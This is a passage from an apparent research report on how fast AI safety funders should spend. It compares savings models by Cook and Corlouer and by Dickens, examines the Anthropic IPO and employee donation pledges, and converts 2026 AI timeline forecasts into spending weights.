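Cook and Corlouer found that a funder who expects AI soon is only occasionally right to save for a late arrival because little can be done in time for an early one. For this to be right, success must be very unlikely now but much more likely after an amount of preparation that the funder can achieve within a few decades. Other catastrophes must also be unlikely to happen in the meantime, and influence must either stay fairly cheap or not matter much.

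In the model's example, the median arrival date is 2030, but the chance of success would have been only 0.1% if AI had arrived in 2022. Research can also largely replace influence. Spending quickly would still leave success unlikely if AI arrived early, while savings could pay for a real chance if it arrived late. If no affordable amount of spending could reach the range where the chance of success rises steeply, this reason to save disappears, and spending in the model is steadier.

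The opposite wager is to spend quickly in case AI arrives early, even though the funder expects it to arrive late. In the model, this makes sense when research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence either fades quickly or soon becomes expensive. With the default inputs, half of the influence is gone in 2.8 years, and 8% is left after ten. The price factor had fallen to 60% of its 2015 level by 2022 and eventually falls to 2%, when the same spending would buy a thirtieth as much influence as in 2022. If the funder will not be able to afford the influence that success requires, saving for a late arrival is of little use, and it is better to buy influence while it is cheap, in case AI arrives early.

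Investing in AI companies to influence their decisions has certainly become more expensive. Cook and Corlouer suggested that this might cost about $100 million a year. Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion in November 2026, and at that valuation $100 million buys less than 0.01% of the company. Contacts with officials or individual researchers may not have become more expensive at the same pace, so a funder has to judge separately for each kind of influence whether saved money will grow faster than opportunities are lost.

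### Inputs that events have overtaken

Cook and Corlouer published the model in October 2022. Of the $32.3 billion they counted within effective altruism, $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. Their estimate of past growth also included his fortune, and without it the money had grown by only about 6% a year since 2015.

Their central arrival date came from Metaculus, where the median was 2040, two years later than Ord's and nine years later than Greenblatt's. Spending has since grown. Coefficient Giving gave about $244 million to AI risk in the seven years to 2022, less than it committed in August 2026 alone.

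The model also leaves out research that the funder doesn't pay for. Cook and Corlouer considered this its biggest weakness, particularly for people who expect AI late. It matters more now that companies and governments run large safety programmes. The conditions for each wager are still useful because they don't depend on the size of the fortune in 2022, but a funder should recalculate the spending rates, which do, with new numbers before adopting them.

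### Why Dickens's model spends more slowly

Michael Dickens disputed Ord's view that the field is hedging well against early arrival. His *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model, in which AI is safe if donors have paid for enough research by the time it arrives, and everyone dies if they have not. Nobody knows when AI will arrive or how much research is enough. With a median arrival date around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at 3% of capital a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% afterwards. If it is a century away, the best plan is to spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year.

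Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about the chance of success, so leftover money has no value to it. Dickens's donors want money left if AI turns out well, and the model values it as the logarithm of the remaining capital. A logarithm falls without limit as capital approaches zero, so these donors never spend everything. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, and the donors spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes the entire budget at once.

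Dickens's annual rates also look slower than they are. In the model, donors decide only once a decade and money turns into research instantly, so a rate of 5% a year means spending about half of the capital in one decision. Cook and Corlouer's highest rate is still much faster. If a funder spends 35% of its capital each year and the rest grows by 20%, only about 14% of the original sum is left after eight years.

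The better model for a funder depends on what money could do after AI arrives safely. Dickens acknowledges that philanthropic money might be almost useless by then, or might give people a head start in improving the world. A foundation with other causes also has good uses for its money before AI arrives, so it should spend less on safety than Cook and Corlouer's funder would. A donor interested only in preventing takeover has little reason to save money for afterwards.

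Dickens also considered a version in which the field is short of people rather than money. Suppose it has 1% of the labour it needs, recruiting returns 20% a year, and AI's median date is 2050. In the model, everyone works on recruiting until 2050. This is too extreme to follow, but it shows that giving now can be a form of saving. Cook and Corlouer's alternative model similarly assumes that the community's whole capacity, including its people, skills and trust, grows by 40% a year at first, twice as fast as its money. The number of full-time safety workers grew at roughly that rate between 2022 and 2025. A grant may return more than shares if it causes even part of such growth, but it returns much less if the field would have grown anyway.

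### Many funders are playing a game

Cook and Corlouer model a single funder who doesn't have to consider what other donors will do. Philip Trammell, an economist who studies the timing of philanthropy, objected that this changes the problem. A funder who controls the whole budget can look for the best spending schedule, but one who controls only part of it has to predict how others will spend and react. That makes the problem a game, which becomes hard to solve when the model includes many complications. Trammell uses a simple game in his own work and reaches different conclusions.

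Suppose safety donors own $10 billion. They can spend $1 billion now, but the other $9 billion is in shares that they cannot sell until next year. If the right rate for the group is 12% this year, it should spend $1.2 billion, which is more than the available cash. The donors with cash should therefore spend all of it. They should hold some back only if they doubt that the shareholders will eventually give.

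Conversely, two foundations may both save their money because each expects the other to pay for an urgent project, leaving it unfunded. A single funder would not make this mistake because it would have no other funder to rely on.

Cook accepted the point but thought that treating donors as one funder was a good enough approximation, since donors who want to prevent an AI catastrophe share a goal. This was more plausible in 2022, when one foundation made most of the grants, than it is now, when thousands of Anthropic employees are about to become donors.

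Trammell also found errors that he thought made the model's numbers unreliable. For example, the value of money spent in the last months before AI arrives depended on whether the user entered it in dollars or in millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results assume no such spending. The error therefore does not affect the table of spending rates, but it is a reason to distrust the model's separate finding that a warning period greatly improves the chance of success.

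### Investments that do best when time is short

The break-even rule uses one growth rate, as if investments did equally well whenever AI arrives. Shares in AI companies probably won't. They should rise most if AI advances quickly, and less if progress stalls. To allow for this, let G(early) be the growth of the money if AI arrives during the wait, and G(late) its growth if AI does not. Let w be the good done by a dollar that is still unspent when AI arrives, relative to a dollar given today. Waiting then pays when:

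G(late) × (1 − q) × v + G(early) × q × w > 1

Suppose AI shares rise tenfold over five years if AI arrives in that time and by 30% if it doesn't. With a 20% chance of arrival, the average growth is about threefold (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1.3 = 3.04). A donor who put this average into the simple rule, with v at 1, would get 3.04 × 0.8 = 2.43 and conclude that waiting was far better. But most of the average comes from the scenario in which the money may come too late. The table shows the correct result for different values of w.

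| Good done by a dollar unspent when AI arrives (w) | 20% chance of arrival | 50% chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 2.04 | 3.15 |

If the money is useless once AI arrives, waiting barely breaks even in one case and clearly loses in the other. But AI shares can be worth holding even if w is small. With a 50% chance of arrival, a w of 0.07 is enough, because the donor has ten times as many dollars.

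Much of the disagreement about saving comes from different estimates of w. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a funder would have about six months' warning and could use only a tenth of the money in that time, partly because some assets are slow to sell. They also guessed that doubling research spending in those months would barely increase the amount of research done. MacAskill expects donors to be able to buy large amounts of AI research labour during a takeoff, which would make w much higher. Cook and Corlouer's guess predates the AI systems that make such purchases plausible, but a donor would still have to sell the shares within the same few months.

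A donor's w also depends on what other people own. Manifund pointed out that if a rise in AI shares enriches every donor, each donor's fraction of total funding stays the same. Opponents of AI regulation also tend to own AI shares, so a tenfold gain may buy no more political influence than the original sum would have bought before prices rose.

### The debate over selling AI shares to give now

In 2025, some safety advocates urged employees of leading AI companies to sell most of the shares they planned to donate and give the money away immediately. They argued that much more money would arrive within a year or two, and that earlier grants would help organisations grow enough to use it. They estimated that safety advocates were spending about $10 million a year to influence US policy, while AI industry figures had announced more than $100 million to oppose regulation. Donors who feared missing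 further gains could buy other AI investments, such as Nvidia shares, and sell them whenever a good opportunity appeared.

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes a related argument that Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, made to ordinary donors that December. Kaufman imagined a charity that will receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give half each year or give it all now. The second $100,000 would add 9% to this year's funding but only 1% to next year's.

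If returns are logarithmic within each year, the money does about nine times as much good this year. But Cotton-Barratt's models count all the money spent by the deadline, whenever donors gave it. If AI arrives after both years, a dollar from either year adds the same amount, and Kaufman's advantage disappears. Giving early still helps if AI might arrive before the later donation, or if the charity needs time to grow, as Kaufman had seen in practice. The case for giving early is therefore stronger for a grant that lets an organisation hire managers than for one that pays for computing power it could buy just as well next year.

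People who kept their Anthropic shares have done very well so far. In February 2026, shortly after investors valued the company at $380 billion, it let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell. The shares that Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away were worth about $38 billion at the $380 billion valuation and $112 billion at the price in the company's November stock market listing. So on paper, an employee who sold in February to give immediately could have given roughly three times as much by waiting until November.

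Selling could still have been right. A threefold return is less than the ninefold advantage in Kaufman's example, though probably more than the advantage of most actual grants made in February over grants made next spring. The gain was also uncertain at the time, and early sellers would have come out ahead if the share price had fallen. The rise may be partly a sign that AI is arriving sooner, in which case the shareholders have more money but less time to use it. Policy funding has also grown, as the advocates of selling predicted. Anthropic alone has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

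### Anthropic's listing and the money behind it

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion, the most in any initial public offering. Banks then used their option to buy more shares, which brought the total sold to 1.127 billion at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion. That money belongs to the company, while donors' wealth depends on the later share price, which fell to $87.64 on 23 November and reached a record of about $119 on 3 December, according to the Chinese market report *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (每日经济新闻, 2026).

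Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources of charitable money, none of which donors can yet spend freely:

- **The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund** holds 846.8 million shares, worth about $100 billion at the December record. The company has not said when the fund will start giving. Its board may add another 2% of the company each time the value rises by half, and the share price was within 5% of the first reported threshold, $124.50.
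- **Employees** have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares at a price of $95, which would draw about $53 billion more in matching shares from the company. Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the offering, or until mid-May 2027, though earnings results could bring the date forward.
- **The co-founders** have pledged 80% of their shares. They may have to wait up to a year to sell some of them, and the company's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

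At the December record, the fund, the employees' shares and the matching shares were worth roughly $195 billion, and the founders' pledges another $160 billion. If AI arrives at the end of 2027, employees may have had only seven months to sell, and the founders only six weeks to sell the last of their shares. This is a case where w is low, because large holdings could do little good in an early scenario even though they would be worth most there.

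Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety, because the founders have not chosen recipients, and global health and animal charities also hope for donations. If a tenth of the pledges went to safety, it would be worth about $25 billion at the $83 offer price. Spending 5% of that a year would provide $1.2 billion, and spending 35% a year would provide $8.7 billion. The main safety funders are giving about $1.8 billion in 2026, so even on this cautious assumption, the new donors could double the field's funding or increase it much further.

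These donors may also take a long time to start giving. But AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) quotes a historian of philanthropy, Benjamin Soskis, who thinks the urgency of AI should make them give faster than earlier technology millionaires, few of whom gave away most of their wealth. Donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement, so an employee's gift can sit in one for years before it reaches a working charity. Moskovitz and Tuna, Coefficient Giving's main donors, made their commitment harder to reverse last year by moving their large Anthropic stake into a nonprofit. Shares in OpenAI may follow, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects the company to list in 2027.

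Charities have reason to be careful about expanding before the money comes. When FTX collapsed in 2022, organisations lost grants they had relied on from its Future Fund, and people who had left jobs to start safety projects found far less funding than they expected. Anthropic has a real product and real revenue, so courts are unlikely to claw back donations as they did after FTX's fraud. But if the share price falls or donors change their minds, a charity could still have staff it can't pay. A donor who gives cash now can reduce that risk by paying for a year or two of an organisation's growth in full.

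Some groups will stay short of money even if every pledge is kept. METR, which tests leading AI systems for dangerous abilities, protects its independence by refusing donations from AI companies and their executives. Organisations that campaign to pause AI development are also unlikely to receive much from people whose wealth depends on it. The prospect of Anthropic money is a reason to give early to projects that donors with that money will later fund. For groups they won't fund, a dollar may be worth nearly as much in two years as it is today, so a donor loses less by waiting.

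## The weights that current forecasts imply

Anyone deciding how much to spend before 2029 needs a probability that AI arrives by then. The figures published in 2026 range from close to zero to more than 60%, partly because forecasters disagree about the pace of progress and partly because they are predicting the dates of different events.

### What each forecast dates

The AI Futures Project's November update covers two milestones. The group expects a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), an AI that could replace a company's human researchers, in 2027. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and Lifland and colleagues give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

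The update is based largely on one measurement at one company. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Among the simulated histories that match this speed-up, the median date for SAR is February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

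*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) rejects the conclusion about TED-AI, although Tadepalli had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier explainer. Evidence that AI is automating AI research doesn't show how hard the next step is, and that step may depend on collecting data in other fields. A funder could therefore accept the forecast for SAR and still expect TED-AI much later.

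Two forecasts of automated AI research are easier to compare. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, gives at least a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Greenblatt gives about a 26% chance of full automation by the same date, meaning that a company could dismiss all its human researchers and lose only about 5% of its speed. Greenblatt gives 30% for a weaker milestone, "parity", at which a company would lose less by dismissing its researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020.

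Greenblatt's median forecast is early 2031 for parity and about three and a half years later for TED-AI. But if parity comes before 2035, Greenblatt expects TED-AI to follow in only about 1.75 years. Both figures can hold because each stage has some chance of taking a very long time, and those chances accumulate across successive stages. The shorter figure is the better one for a funder planning for the period between the milestones.

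Ord forecasts when transformative AI, with the power to take over the world, will arrive. In March, Ord put the chance at 10% within three years and 20% within five, with a median of 2038. According to Wiblin, Ord kept the median in August but could not rule out arrival within nine months.

The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey conducted in April and May. Its milestone is a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance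 by 2039. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. AI could become able to take over well before it meets that definition, so these dates are a poor guide to the deadline for preventing takeover.

There is also some reason to think the panel's forecasts are too slow. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take human experts 3.4 hours. One model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Errors over 18 months are only weak evidence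 about a forecast for 2050.

Greenblatt's and Ord's figures predate the METR report, and other people have changed their forecasts since. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. The round-up also has a section on sceptics.

### Three forecasts in common periods

The table sorts three of the forecasts into the periods used below. An asterisk marks a figure that involves interpolation or an assumption.

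| Forecast | Milestone | Before 2029 | 2029–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | 65%* | 25%* | 10%* |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research | 26% | 44%* | 30%* |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 10%* | 35%* | 55%* |

The first row is the least certain. It assigns 50%, the middle of the group's range, to TED-AI arriving before 2028, and another 15% to it arriving in 2028. The split of the remaining 35% is a guess.

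Greenblatt's forecast needs filling in only for the later periods. The March figures (25% by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031) imply about a 15% chance each year that AI research becomes fully automated, if it hasn't already. Greenblatt expects growth in computing power to start slowing within about three years, so the table assumes a rate of about 8% a year after March 2031. That leaves 30% for dates after 2036, compared with 20% at the earlier rate.

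Ord's 10% covers the time until March 2029, so it is slightly too high for the first period. A straight line from 20% in early 2031 to 50% in 2038 gives about 45% by the end of 2036.

The expert panel is missing because it published no figure for any year before 2039. At least 80% of its probability falls after 2036.

### Nine sets of weights

Three leverage profiles, which set how useful a dollar is in each period, are used to convert these probabilities into weights. The flat profile treats a dollar as equally useful in every period. Another uses Levin's multipliers of 3, 1 and 1/3, from Coefficient Giving's newsletter Multiplier. Levin applied them to decision periods, but this report applies them to arrival dates.

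The third profile uses the value of a future without takeover, which Taylor and MacAskill estimated for Forethought. Averaging their corrected values for each date, and setting 2035 to 1, gives 0.74 for 2027 and 0.58 for 2045. Each of the three dates stands for a whole period here, which is crude because 2035 is near the end of its period and 2045 represents everything after 2036. The profile also assumes that a dollar reduces takeover risk by the same number of percentage points whenever AI arrives. It therefore leaves out neglectedness and the difficulty of spending money quickly, and is not Forethought's full view of leverage.

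| Forecast | Leverage profile | Before 2029 | 2029–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Flat | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| AI Futures Project | Levin | 87% | 11% | 1% |
| AI Futures Project | Forethought values | 61% | 32% | 7% |
| Greenblatt | Flat | 26% | 44% | 30% |
| Greenblatt | Levin | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| Greenblatt | Forethought values | 24% | 55% | 22% |
| Ord | Flat | 10% | 35% | 55% |
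| Ord | Levin | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Ord | Forethought values | 10% | 47% | 43% |

Some rows do not sum to 100% because of rounding. For Ord's forecast with Levin's multipliers, the products are 0.10 × 3 = 0.30, 0.35 × 1 = 0.35 and 0.55 × 1/3 = 0.18. They sum to 0.83, so the first weight is 0.30 ÷ 0.83 = 36%.

Whether dates or leverage affect the weights more depends on which forecasts are compared. Moving from the AI Futures Project's forecast to Ord's lowers the early weight by 51 to 55 points, whichever leverage profile is used. Replacing Levin's multipliers with Forethought's values lowers it by 26 to 35 points. For these two forecasts, the disagreement about dates therefore changes the early weight more than the disagreement about leverage.

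Greenblatt's and Ord's forecasts differ by 14 to 23 points of early weight. Switching between the two leverage profiles changes the early weight by more than that under either forecast. Agreeing on how much a dollar can achieve before 2029 would therefore narrow their disagreement more than agreeing on when AI will arrive.

For a funder who can't choose between the forecasts, the weights also depend mostly on the leverage estimates. Averaging all three forecasts puts almost exactly a third of the probability in each period. The early period's weight is then 69% with Levin's multipliers and 32% with Forethought's values. The average is only a rough guide because the forecasts are for different milestones.

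### Break-even leverage ratios

A funder who distrusts all the multipliers can ask how large one would have to be. If leverage is the same in both later periods, the early period has the largest weight when:

leverage before 2029 ÷ leverage later > probability of the likelier later period ÷ probability before 2029

The last column sets a stricter test, in which early arrival must outweigh all later dates together.

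| Forecast | Ratio for the largest single weight | Ratio to outweigh all later dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Greenblatt | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Ord | 5.5 | 9 |
| Expert panel | about 40 | about 50 |

The panel's row assumes a 2% chance of arrival before 2029. If that chance were 4%, the row's ratios would still be above 20. Under Clark's forecast, early arrival has the largest weight whenever the ratio is above about 0.7.

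Levin's multiplier of 3 is well above Greenblatt's break-even ratio and below Ord's. Ord's ratio falls to 3.5 if a dollar achieves only a third as much after 2036, because the middle period is then the main alternative. At 3.5, a small change in the forecast or the multiplier would change the ranking.

The ranking of the periods also depends on where they begin and end. Only about two years remain before 2029, while the middle period, 2029–2036, lasts eight. On Ord's forecast with Levin's multipliers, the early period has 18 points of weight per year and the middle period about 5. A donor choosing work that stays useful for only about a year should compare these annual figures, and could favour early arrival even though the middle period has more total weight.

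### When the forecast moves earlier

The table holds leverage fixed as the forecast changes. In practice, news that AI is closer raises the probability of early arrival and also means that a new grant has less time to make a difference.

Suppose a grant made in January 2027 produces nothing for six months, while the recipient hires, and then pays for eighteen months of steady work. A third of the work is done by the end of 2027 and all of it by the end of 2028. On the AI Futures Project figures, 50 of the 65 early points fall in 2027. If AI arrives at the end of a year, the grant keeps a third of its value on those 50 points and all of it on the other 15, which is equivalent to full value on about 32 points. If 9 of Greenblatt's 26 early points fall in 2027, the same calculation gives 20. The early probability is 2.5 times as high on the AI Futures Project figures as on Greenblatt's, but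 the grant is worth only 1.6 times as much in early scenarios.

A further shift towards 2027 could make the grant worth less, even if the chance of arrival before 2029 stayed the same. If 60 of the 65 points fell in 2027, the grant's value would drop from 32 points to 25.

Even under the AI Futures Project's forecast, early arrival doesn't necessarily deserve priority. If a dollar would achieve less than about 0.4 times as much with arrival before 2029 as with arrival in 2029–2036, it would be better aimed at the middle period. A project that spends its first year hiring could easily fall below that threshold, unless early work is neglected enough to make up the difference.

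Other funders read the same forecasts. If they respond by doubling the total that early work will have received by its deadline, the next dollar there would achieve half as much, assuming logarithmic returns. Levin's figure of 3 would fall to 1.5, just below the 1.7 that Greenblatt's forecast requires.

Like the AI Futures Project, Greenblatt mostly leaves a deliberate slowdown out of the forecast. If a slowdown would move all of the early probability into 2029–2036, the two periods tie on the AI Futures Project figures, with flat leverage, once the chance of a slowdown reaches 31%. Someone who thinks governments or companies are likely to slow AI development should lower the early weight before using the table, even if they find the technical forecast convincing.

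### Better estimates of leverage

Hundreds of people have contributed to AI forecasts, but most of the published leverage figures are guesses by a few people. A larger survey would help, particularly if it included people who don't work for the main funders or depend on their grants.

Such a survey should name one milestone and ask how much a further $10 million would reduce takeover risk if AI reached it in 2028, 2033 or 2045. It should then ask the same about $1 billion, since the shortage of people matters far more at that scale. Respondents would need to ignore how likely each date is and say whether they had allowed for the time it takes to hire. These two requirements would catch most of the double counting that the existing multipliers may contain.

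The result also depends on how the answers are combined. If one person thinks a dollar does three times as much good in the early scenario and another thinks it does a third as much, the average ratio is 1.67 in favour of early arrival. Averaging the same two answers as late-to-early ratios gives 1.67 in favour of late arrival. Asking each person for the effect at each date, and averaging those effects before dividing, avoids this problem.

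Grant records could replace part of the guesswork. For grants made between 2022 and 2024, funders could publish when they committed the money, when the first new person started, and how much work was finished after one, two and three years. They could then measure what share of a grant's work can be finished before a two-year deadline, separately for new organisations, existing teams and purchases of computing power. These measurements wouldn't show how much the work reduced the risk of takeover. To estimate that, funders could ask AI companies and governments which results they had used and how long after the grant they began using them.
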